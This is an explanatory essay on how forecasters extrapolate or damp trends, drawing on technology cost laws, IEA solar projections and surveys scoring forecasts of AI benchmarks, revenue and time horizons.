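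Crump and colleagues explain this with a model in which forecasters divide every surprise into a lasting part, a temporary part and noise. Suppose growth comes in 1 percentage point above expectations. The forecaster treats 0.1 points of that as a lasting change and 0.5 points as a temporary one that halves each quarter, and ignores the rest as noise. The forecast for the next quarter rises by 0.35 points, but the long-run forecast by only 0.1. When forecasters consider several variables together, a surprise in unemployment can also change their long-run forecast for growth.

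But two forecasts can move together without being coherent. In *Forecast Disagreement about Long-run Macroeconomic Relationships*, Kuang, Tang and colleagues (2022) examined whether forecasters follow standard growth theory, in which output, consumption and investment share a long-run trend. The ratio of consumption to output may therefore drift for a while but should return to its long-run level. Economists call series that share a trend in this way cointegrated.

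US data from 1981 to 2018 support the idea of a stable ratio to output fairly well for consumption and more weakly for investment. Kuang and colleagues then tested forecasts for one to four quarters ahead from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. For most individual forecasters, they found no sign that forecasts of output and consumption kept to a stable ratio. The share of forecasters with no sign of a stable ratio was generally even higher for output and investment.

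These two studies of professionals use different surveys, and their findings are compatible. Suppose a forecaster cuts their output forecast from 100 to 98 and their consumption forecast from 70 to 69.3 after bad news. Both forecasts fall, but consumption rises from 70% of output to 70.7%. If similar revisions accumulate, the ratio can change a lot.

The evidence that forecasters ignore the long-run relation is weaker than it appears. If the actual ratio is stable, the forecast ratio can drift away from it permanently only if the errors in the two forecasts also drift apart. That would be odd for forecasts one quarter ahead, since people can see the latest figures before each new forecast. Statistical tests may miss a stable ratio in a limited series, and later revisions to the official data may make it harder to detect. Kuang and colleagues used several tests and allowed for structural breaks,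 which reduces these concerns but doesn't remove them.

### A shared outlook can look like a shared rule

A person's forecasts for different variables can also resemble each other because the person is generally optimistic or pessimistic. Choukhmane and Earnest (2026), in *Correlated Beliefs*, surveyed a representative sample of US adults twice about asset returns, work, inflation and life expectancy. A few common factors accounted for much of the correlation between these beliefs, and people's beliefs were fairly persistent between the two surveys. Few people could be applying one trend-following rule to both the stock market and their own life expectancy, so a correlation between someone's forecasts is weak evidence of a shared rule.

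Comparing indicators with different growth rates can help distinguish someone who has the same outlook on both from someone who applies the same rule to both. Suppose one indicator grew by 10% last year and another by 50%. A general optimist who adds 5 percentage points to each growth rate will forecast 15% and 55%, which are 1.5 and 1.1 times last year's rates. Someone who multiplies each rate by 1.2 will forecast 12% and 60%. Both people are optimistic about both indicators, but only the second uses a single coefficient.

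## How well do simple rules predict real technologies?

Damping a trend is a mistake only if the trend continues. To find out how often technology trends continue, researchers have used historical cost data for dozens of technologies, from transistors to beer, to test how well simple rules would have predicted their costs.

### Formulas for progress

Moore's law began as Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In its general form, the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year:

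cost = B × exp(−mt)

Here t is the time in years, B is the cost at the start and m is the rate of decline. If m is 0.1, the cost falls by about 10% a year. This is the constant-growth rule, with the growth rate taken from a long record instead of the last two values.

Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, from his work on airplanes, that cost depends on experience:

cost = B × x^(−w)

Here x is the total number of units ever produced. If w is 0.32, every doubling of x cuts the cost by 20%. Economists often interpret Wright's law as learning by doing. If Wright's law is right, a government can bring costs down sooner by subsidising production, whereas under Moore's law costs fall with time, however much anyone produces.

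Neither formula has a limit, but the use of a technology can't grow forever. Forecasters therefore often use an S-shaped logistic curve:

value = L ÷ (1 + exp(−k(t − c)))

L is the ceiling, k is the early growth rate and c is the time when the value reaches half of L. The ceiling hardly affects the early part of the curve, which makes forecasting difficult. The table shows three curves that start at 1 with k = 0.3.

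| Years after the start | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 16.9 | 19.7 | 20.1 |
| 20 | 80 | 288 | 403 |

A little noise in the first five years would completely hide the difference between logistic and exponential growth. *Modeling timelines for translational science in cancer; the impact of technological maturation*, for example, fitted logistic curves to the logarithm of the number of papers published on various technologies, but couldn't fit one for three technologies that still seemed to be growing exponentially. Growth curves have still remained popular, according to Tsai and colleagues' review of 25 studies of trend extrapolation.

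### Forecasting from past dates

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared Moore's law, Wright's law and four related formulas on 62 technologies. Each technology had 10 to 39 years of data on production and inflation-adjusted unit cost. The researchers used a method called hindcasting. For every possible past year, they fitted each formula to the data available by then, forecast the later costs and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. This produced 37,745 errors to analyse.

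Wright's law made the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. For the other five formulas, they measured the forecast error in factors of ten, and the square root of that error started at about 0.17 and grew by about 0.025 a year. This means a typical forecast is wrong by about 9% after one year, by a factor of 1.5 after ten years and by a factor of 2.8 after twenty.

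Technologies differed in predictability about ten times as much as the formulas differed in accuracy. A forecaster therefore gains more from knowing whether a technology has a steady record than from choosing between Moore's law and Wright's law.

The two laws perform alike because production usually grows exponentially too. If cumulative production grows at a rate g, Wright's law turns into Moore's law with m = w × g. Suppose production grows at a rate of 0.3, so that it doubles every 2.3 years, and the cost falls at a rate of 0.1. Then the cost falls by 21% with each doubling, or every 2.3 years, and nobody can tell from these data whether experience or time is responsible. Only a large change in production growth would distinguish the laws, and production rarely fell much in this database.

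The test also favored Wright's law by using actual production figures. The law predicts cost from production, so someone forecasting the cost in a future year must also forecast production, which adds another source of error. A later study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. The two laws' forecasts usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

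### A random walk with drift

Nagy and colleagues forecast from a fitted trend line, even when the latest cost was well away from it. Their solar forecast, for example, begins with a sharp drop because solar costs had recently risen above the line. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, instead start from the latest cost. They treat the logarithm of the cost as a random walk with drift:

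log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + random shock

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change in log cost. Shocks are permanent, so if a technology's cost falls faster than expected one year, it isn't expected to fall more slowly later to compensate. The forecast for τ years ahead is the latest log cost plus τ times the average yearly change over the last m years.

If K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, the variance of the forecast error is

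K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term in the brackets comes from future shocks, which add up year by year. The τ²/m term comes from estimating the drift from only m changes. If that estimate is slightly off, the forecast moves further from the truth every year.

Suppose the log price of some device has fallen by an average of 0.2 a year over ten years, with a K of 0.1. The central forecast for five years ahead is exp(−0.2 × 5), or 37% of today's price. The variance is 0.01 × (5 + 2.5) = 0.075, so the standard deviation is 0.27. The range within one standard deviation of the central forecast is exp(−1.27) to exp(−0.73), or about 28% to 48% of today's price. The table shows the same calculation for other horizons.

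| Years ahead | Central forecast, share of today's price | One-standard-deviation band |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 74% to 91% |
| 5 | 37% | 28% to 48% |
| 10 | 14% | 9% to 21% |
| 20 | 1.8% | 0.8% to 4.0% |

Someone who expects the price to fall at only 60% of its past rate would forecast 55% of today's price after five years, which is above the band. Damping as strong as people show in chart experiments can therefore matter even when the future is quite uncertain.

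Farmer and Lafond tested the model by hindcasting on 53 technologies. They based each forecast on only six years of data so that they could make many forecasts. They made 6,391, looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts.

Farmer and Lafond attribute the gap to shocks that come in runs, so that an unusually good year tends to be followed by another. They added a parameter θ to account for this and set it to 0.63 to match the errors. In the example, that widens the five-year band to between about 26% and 53%. The exact value of θ is doubtful, both because of how they chose it and because estimates from the individual technologies averaged only about 0.25.

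Because good years tend to come in runs, forecasters have some reason to follow the latest change, but only for a short time. If the log price usually falls by 0.2 a year and an unexpected shock makes it fall by 0.3, a θ of 0.63 implies a fall of about 0.26 the next year and 0.2 in each year after that. For longer forecasts, a long record helps more than the latest change. Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors shrank as they raised the number of past changes they used from 4 to 16.

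"How Predictable Is Technological Progress?" (Farmer and Lafond, 2016) probably makes progress look more dependable than it is because of how it selects technologies. It starts with 66 and drops 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. A forecaster working at the time could not have known which to drop. Even among the remaining 53, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast more than 11 years ahead, though few records are long enough to test this.

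Farmer and Lafond also made a real forecast of solar module prices. Prices had fallen by about 10% a year, with a K of 0.15, and their central forecast was that this decline would continue. They still saw about a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

### Experts against models

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared versions of Moore's and Wright's laws with structured surveys of experts for six energy technologies. They made forecasts from various past years and checked them against costs in 2019. *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, an article from CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service, lists the technologies: nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolysis cell, which make hydrogen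 from water.

The models' ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' median forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies. But both approaches underestimated progress, and their median forecasts of the 2019 cost were too high for five of the six technologies.

The evidence is thin because it covers only six technologies over at most ten years, and the same climate policies affected several of them at once. Meng and colleagues warn against concluding that models generally beat experts, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a release from the Italian climate research centre CMCC. Forecasters may also have only expert judgment to rely on when a new technology has no cost record.

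These errors were also in the opposite direction from those Farmer and Lafond found at long horizons. Their data included many chemicals and household goods, while Meng and colleagues studied energy technologies during a decade of strong policy support. A correction for past errors that improves forecasts for one group could easily worsen them for the other.

Onshore wind costs fell faster than most experts surveyed in 2015 expected, and faster than the long-term trend would have predicted. Over about five years, the learning rate (the percentage fall in cost with each doubling of production) was 35% to 46%, two to four times its long-term level, according to Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions*.

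Beiter, Wiser and colleagues surveyed experts again in 2020 for *Expert Elicitation Survey Predicts 37% to 49% Declines in Wind Energy Costs*. The experts' forecasts of costs in 2050 were half those made in 2015. They had lowered their forecasts after costs fell, as users of the adaptive rule would. They expected costs to fall by only about 1.5% to 2.2% a year over the next 30 years.

Experts also tend to be overconfident. In *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) report that actual costs and performance fall outside experts' ranges too often. One possible remedy is to ask experts about something they know better than future costs. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues (2024) asked experts how complex a technology's components are and how much customisation they need, then projected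 costs from the learning rates of similar technologies. For solar, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of the actual costs.

*Clean technology cost projections*, from 2025, notes that many cost projections for solar power and batteries are still too high. *The structure of technological learning*, from 2026, shows that Wright's law can give quite different forecasts for hydrogen equipment, even with the same learning rate, depending on whose production the forecaster counts as experience. If factories in one country learn from those in another, global production is the right measure, but if they don't, costs will fall more slowly.

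### The solar forecasts of the International Energy Agency

The best-known underestimates of a technology come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. In scenarios from its yearly *World Energy Outlook* published between 2002 and 2010, the world would add 1 to 5 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2015. It added 50, according to Unearthed's *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), an article from the campaign group Greenpeace.

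*A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how each new Outlook started from the latest actual additions, then kept yearly additions about constant. The Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra made this pattern famous in a chart. It is the naive rule for additions. For total capacity, it is trend-following with γ = 1 on an ordinary scale, since adding the same amount every year gives a straight line. So the same scenario can look like no extrapolation or full extrapolation, depending on whether a reader considers additions or total capacity.

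The 2018 Outlook was even more cautious. In its baseline scenario, yearly additions declined steadily until 2035, as pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reported. The IEA gave some of its reasons in a commentary, *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?*, where it questioned how long growth driven mainly by China could last. It put yearly additions at just under 20 GW in 2010, 40 GW in 2014 and 97 GW in 2017. In 2025 the world added 605 GW, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). The table shows what simple rules would have forecast from the figures up to 2017.

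| Rule applied to yearly additions | Forecast for 2025, GW |
|---|---|
| Naive | 97 |
| Repeat the average yearly rise of 2014–2017 | 249 |
| Repeat the average percentage growth of 2010–2017 | about 590 or slightly more |
| Repeat the average percentage growth of 2014–2017 | about 1,030 |
| Actual | 605 |

Extrapolating seven years of percentage growth gives a very good forecast, but extrapolating three years gives one that is 70% too high. This is also only one technology, chosen because its growth surprised people.

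The IEA replies that its scenarios are not forecasts. The main scenario in those Outlooks was meant to show where existing and planned policies would lead. The IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage*, part of the 2025 Outlook, again presents several scenarios, "none of which is a forecast". The reply is partly fair, because if governments later introduce subsidies that a scenario left out, the extra solar capacity doesn't show that the scenario was wrong about the policies it included.

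But missing policies can't easily explain all the gap. A review of Outlooks since 1993 found that even the scenarios with the most progress towards clean energy vastly underestimated solar growth, according to pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025).

The agency also publishes real forecasts for renewable energy, and those were too low as well. Gabbatiss (2022) calculated in *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision* that by December 2022 the agency expected 76% more growth than it had two years earlier. Part of that increase came from new policies after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which no trend rule would have predicted.

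### The case for damping

Steven Schnaars reviewed 30 years of published business forecasts for new technologies, products and markets and found, by contrast, that most were too high (cited in Gardner, 2015, *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*). Accelerating trends had led to the largest errors.

Gardner and Eddie McKenzie developed a statistical method in the 1980s that makes a trend fade as the forecast goes further ahead:

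forecast h steps ahead = current level + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h) × current trend

The damping parameter φ (phi), between 0 and 1, works like γ in repeated trend-following, but Gardner and McKenzie's method estimates the level and trend from the whole series, with more weight on recent values.

In the earlier example, where the log price falls by 0.2 a year, a φ of 0.9 makes little difference at first. The forecast for next year is 84% of today's price instead of 82%. After five years it is 48% instead of 37%, and after twenty it is 21% instead of 1.8%. The choice of φ therefore matters most for long forecasts, which also have the least evidence to guide it.

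Gardner and McKenzie fitted the damped trend method to the 3,003 series of the M3 competition, a large public contest between forecasting methods. The fitted φ implied some damping in 84% of the series, and in about half of those it left almost no trend. Gardner knows of only one method that has beaten the damped trend in a published comparison, the Theta method in M3. Theta is equivalent to continuing half the slope of a fitted straight line. Gardner advocates the damped trend, but a review of forecasting research by Robert Fildes and colleagues also treats it as a benchmark for other methods to beat.

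These results don't transfer directly to technology. Most business series are noisy and their trends often change, while the cost of transistors fell by around 40% a year for decades. Gardner accepts that the damped trend may forecast too little change when a series has a strong trend. A rising straight line on an ordinary scale also already implies a falling percentage growth rate, so evidence against extending straight lines in sales doesn't show that a forecaster should damp a straight line in logs. Farmer and Lafond's finding that progress was slightly slower than forecast beyond 11 years is more relevant, and it supports only mild damping.

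Damping can correctly predict that growth will slow but greatly overestimate how much, as it would have for a forecaster in 2017 who expected solar power's yearly additions to stop growing. Those additions grew by about 34% a year from 2014 to 2017 and by 26% a year from 2017 to 2025, which is equivalent to a γ of about 0.77 on a log scale.

The IEA now expects growth in yearly solar additions to slow sharply. pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) reports that the agency forecast a slight fall in additions between 2026 and 2028, then a rise to nearly 700 GW in 2030. Compared with 605 GW in 2025, that is growth of about 3% a year, or a γ of about 0.13 relative to the growth since 2017. The agency attributes the slowdown to policy changes in China and the United States, which a rule based only on past additions would miss.

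## What rules have AI forecasters used, and how accurate were they?

Several organisations now collect numerical forecasts of AI progress and later score them. Some forecasters also explain how they reached their numbers, so we can compare the rule they describe with the one their numbers imply.

### The 2025 AI Digest survey

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast where AI would stand a year later. It found most of them through X and its own newsletter. Epoch AI analysed the results together with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario "AI 2027". Most participants had some experience in AI, though usually no more than five years. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

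Five of the questions were about benchmarks. Soon after the survey opened, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised some of the starting scores. The table gives the scores after o3 in brackets. The last column shows the forecast rise divided by the actual rise, both measured from the later starting score.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast rise ÷ actual rise |
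|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% | 1.77 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% | 0.96 |

Two medians were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high, so the group did not consistently underestimate change. The extrapolation coefficient, γ, compares a forecast with the previous change, not the outcome, so the last column does not show γ.

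A few dozen people gave reasons for their forecasts. On Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low, some argued that the tasks were hard instead of extrapolating the existing trend. Others expected companies not to publicize high scores, because skill at hacking would invite scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, some people reasoned that scores rise quickly on the steep part of an S-curve, and forecast a value close to a ceiling of about 90%. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly right and is puzzled that scores stopped near 81%.

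On RE-Bench, the starting code scores 0 and a strong human solution scores 1, but AI systems can score higher. The best possible average is about 1.82, which some other participants apparently ignored, since they forecast higher scores. Those whose forecasts fell in the middle of the range tended to rely on past rates of improvement, but got different answers depending on which data they extrapolated.

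The medians also combine forecasts from people who started from different values. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 of the 413 people on the leaderboard answered before o3 and 275 afterwards. A forecast of 40% on FrontierMath is 20 times a starting score of 2%, but only about 1.7 times a starting score of 24%. Some people also seem to have used an outdated SWE-bench score, because AI Digest took several weeks to update the figures it showed them.

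### Why the revenue forecast was too low

AI Digest also asked forecasters to predict the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which is their December revenue multiplied by 12. The median forecast was $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion, 1.9 times as much.

Part of the gap came from an outdated starting value. AI Digest showed participants a revenue figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue for August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached about $6.4 billion, 1.36 times as much. The median forecast was 3.4 times the figure shown, but revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8 in 2025, which adds another factor of 1.4 to the gap. The two errors are almost equally large on a log scale.

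This split assumes that people multiplied the figure they were shown by a year's growth. Many of those who gave reasons did mention growth of two to three times a year, but that gives only $9.4 billion to $14.1 billion, less than the median forecast. Some may have noticed that the starting figure was from August. The median implies growth of 3.4 times over the 16 months to December 2025, or about 2.5 times a year, which is in the middle of the range they mentioned. If forecasters did account for the extra months, the whole miss came from expecting too little growth. Only 33 people explained their revenue forecasts, and the others may have used a different rule.

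Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who finished third in the survey, forecast about $17 billion in revenue. A year later, she tried to reconstruct her method on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She recalled confusing annualised revenue with total revenue for the year, and at first blamed her error on that. She then concluded that she must have multiplied the starting figure by a growth factor, in which case the confusion made no difference.

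Forecasters instead overestimated how much public concern would grow. About 0.4% of Americans named computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem in late 2024. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 2%, and the outcome was about 0.6%. Epoch AI suspects that many participants just picked a small round number above the current figure.

### One forecaster, several rules

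In January 2026, Cotra published forecasts for the end of the year and gave the trends behind several of them. One forecast was for the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A 50% time horizon of five hours means a system succeeds about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert five hours.

| Indicator | Latest value | Trend Cotra cited | Forecast for end of 2026 | Rule the number implies |
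|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 4 h 49 min | a little under two doublings a year | 24 hours | constant growth, slightly speeded up |
| Epoch AI's index of 37 benchmarks | 154 | 15.5 points a year | 169 | last change repeated (γ ≈ 1) |
| Combined revenue of the three companies | $30.5 billion | about 5 times a year | $110 billion | damped growth (γ ≈ 0.8 on a log scale) |
| Optimists about AI minus pessimists | 4.4 points | none | 4 points | almost naive |

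Cotra therefore used at least three different rules in one sitting. She also adjusted one of them because progress usually slows near the top of a benchmark. An index value of 169 corresponds to about 85% on the original FrontierMath problems, but she expected about 80%.

Her revenue forecast doesn't match her description of it. She called it an increase of about five times, the same as her estimate for 2025, but $110 billion is only 3.6 times $30.5 billion. Multiplying by five would have given about $150 billion. A researcher would code the forecast as constant growth if they had only her description, but as damping if they had only her figure.

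Cotra explained her time-horizon forecast in a follow-up on the same blog, *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). The long-run trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and she raised this to 24 because growth might have sped up recently. In February, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after the model she had started from. She concluded that 24 hours was much too low and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December.

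Going from 4.8 to 12 hours takes 1.3 doublings, while Cotra's trend implied about 0.4 in that time. But METR's 95% interval for the new model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the estimate alone isn't enough to conclude that growth had sped up. Cotra gave more weight to the individual tasks. The test set had 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

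Cotra also made ten forecasts that weren't based on a data series, such as whether AI could organise a child's birthday party. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she judged in August that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Progress was furthest ahead in mathematics. She had given AI an 80% chance of solving the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, and several systems earned perfect scores in July. AI was still far from being able to plan a wedding. Two AI models did much of the scoring, and she admits that some of the criteria were ambiguous.

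AI Digest repeated its survey for 2026 and stopped taking answers on 25 January. The questions are about how far AI will progress by the end of the year, so the forecasts can't receive final accuracy scores until then. One question is about the doubling time of METR's time horizon in 2026. Traders on a separate Manifold prediction market with the same question, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, put a probability slightly above 50% on a doubling time of less than four months. Cotra's January forecast implied about five months.

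### The record of Bio Anchors

In 2020, Cotra had written a much longer-range forecast, the "Biological Anchors" report. It estimated how much computation would be needed to train an AI system with human-level abilities, using comparisons such as the computing capacity of the human brain. It then projected the growth in available computation to estimate the year when there would be enough. The resulting dates centred on the 2050s.

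The projection multiplied three trends: spending on training, computation per dollar, and the efficiency of algorithms. The product is called effective compute, because halving the operations an algorithm needs is as useful as doubling the hardware. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the assumptions with later estimates based on Epoch AI's data. Cotra's assumptions about spending and computation per dollar were close to those estimates, but she left out the length of training runs, which has also increased.

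Her large error was on algorithmic efficiency, which she assumed would improve by 30% a year. The later estimate is 200% a year, which is a tripling. Over five years, her rate compounds to a factor of 3.7, and the later estimate compounds to a factor of 243.

Cotra had mainly relied on a paper by Hernandez and Brown, who measured how much computation it took to match the 2012 performance of AlexNet, an image-recognition system. That amount had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She deliberately assumed slower progress, partly because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a human-level system that nobody has built yet. On a log scale, her 30% corresponds to a γ of about 0.5.

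Even if she had continued the measured trend in full, she would have forecast only 68% a year. Damping therefore explains about 30% of her error on the log scale, and the other 70% came from using a series that grew more slowly than the one she needed. Astral Codex Ten reports later research in which measured progress differed by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet had become easy, while companies at the frontier were working on harder problems with more room for improvement. This variation also makes the later estimate of 200% uncertain.

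Cotra wrote in the original report that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her projection of computation per dollar was fairly accurate, and of these forecasts it comes closest to a test of AI costs. But it covered the cost of computing, not the price of using a finished model, and AI Digest did not ask about that price in its 2025 survey.

### Superforecasters and domain experts

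The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on subjects such as AI and nuclear war, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. In September 2025, the institute reported on the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to have known outcomes. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

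| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected less progress than occurred, and superforecasters underestimated it by more. The four results are not independent, though, because one unexpected advance in language models could have produced all of them.

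These probabilities are only weak evidence of the rules people used, because someone who expected no change and someone who expected a damped trend could both have put 9% on the same outcome. The participants also overestimated progress in some technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The participants also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did.

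Across all 38 questions, individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that forecast no change and one that continued the current trend. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the trend algorithm. The algorithms had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, but a no-change forecast would have done very badly on the MATH benchmark.

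### What the expert panel's reasons and numbers show

The institute now surveys a larger group every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the group's 339 experts, who include highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff at AI companies and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

Murphy and colleagues analysed 1.7 million words of the participants' reasons to find out what they thought would speed up or slow down AI progress. This analysis does not identify the rule each person used to get from past values to a forecast. For example, two people can both mention an electricity shortage, but one may expect it to slow the trend slightly and the other may expect it to stop the trend. The experts disagreed widely, with differences between them accounting for 51% of the variation in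 forecasts and each person's own uncertainty accounting for the rest.

In a related survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, yet most forecast that the economy would stay close to its historical trend. They cited past growth rates, the slow adoption of new technologies, an ageing population and shortages of infrastructure. Their AI and GDP forecasts can be consistent if adoption is slow enough.

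The starting values given to participants may also have affected the panel's forecasts. Murphy and colleagues told them that generative AI assisted with 2% of American working hours, and the median expert forecast 18% by 2030. A later version of the source put the starting value at about 4.1%. If the experts got 18% by multiplying the original figure by nine, they would have forecast about 37% from the revised one, but if they chose a plausible level for 2030, their forecast might not have changed. According to the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute also revised its report after readers found an error in its treatment of another question.

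Some of the panel's forecasts can already be judged. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. However, the test is very coarse. According to a reader's comment on the article, it had only 15 problems, and the leading models had each solved one. The median forecast for 2026 was therefore equivalent to about two correct answers, and GPT-5.2 gave five.

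The median expert also expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, not counting the harder fourth tier that Epoch AI added in 2025. GPT-6 Astra has nearly solved even that tier, so the forecast was almost certainly much too low.

In April and May 2026, the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon, which is shorter than the 50% version because it requires a higher success rate. The longest horizon measured when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

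The experts' forecast implies a doubling about every seven months from April, close to the long-run rate that Cotra cited. So they may have extended the trend at nearly its full rate, but from a starting value that was soon out of date.

They were much more cautious about later years. The median expert expected the 80% time horizon to reach eight hours in 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes about 1.2 doublings, so these two medians imply one doubling every two and a half to three years after 2026. The superforecasters' median of 2028 implies one every 10 to 20 months. This looks like damping that gets stronger the further ahead people forecast, although the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

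The AI Digest participants forecast benchmark results more accurately than the tournament or the expert panel did. Participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later, so enthusiasm for AI doesn't obviously explain the difference. The groups also forecast different benchmarks at different times, so these results can't show which kind of forecaster uses the better rule.

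A forecaster's choice of starting value can matter even more over longer periods. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) forecasts when AI will automate coding by assuming that "coding uplift" minus one grows exponentially. An uplift of 1 means AI doesn't help, and 2 means it doubles the speed of the work. Starting from 2, uplift reaches 3 after one doubling and 5 after another. The forecaster's median for the current value was 2, with 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible figure. Starting from 1.04 instead would delay every later milestone by four to five doubling times, even at the same growth rate.

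### When would AI match the best human forecasters?

Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger published a forecast in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025) and fully stated the rule behind it. They run ForecastBench, which compares language models with superforecasters on questions about future events. ForecastBench measures accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and the result (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% earns 0.25.

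Superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, where lower is better. The leading models had been improving by about 0.016 a year. Bastani and colleagues extended that trend in a straight line and projected that models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

The date depends on where the line starts. If it starts at GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, the model's gap of 0.020 closes at 0.016 a year in 15 months, in May 2026. The later date presumably comes from a line fitted to several models, which may not pass through the best one.

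ForecastBench averages performance on "dataset" questions, which are generated from statistical series, and "market" questions, which are taken from forecasting platforms. Bastani and colleagues projected parity in June 2026 for the dataset questions and March 2026 for the market questions, both earlier than their date for overall parity. A model that reached parity on both would also reach it overall, but different models led in the two categories, so the best overall score was worse than the average of the two leaders' scores.

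AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall. The straight-line forecast was therefore at most about four months too late, well within its interval. It did better than the expert panel. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that, in a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench baseline in 2028 and the median expert expected it in 2030. But beating the baseline is a stricter test than matching it, and some respondents thought an early win would mean little.

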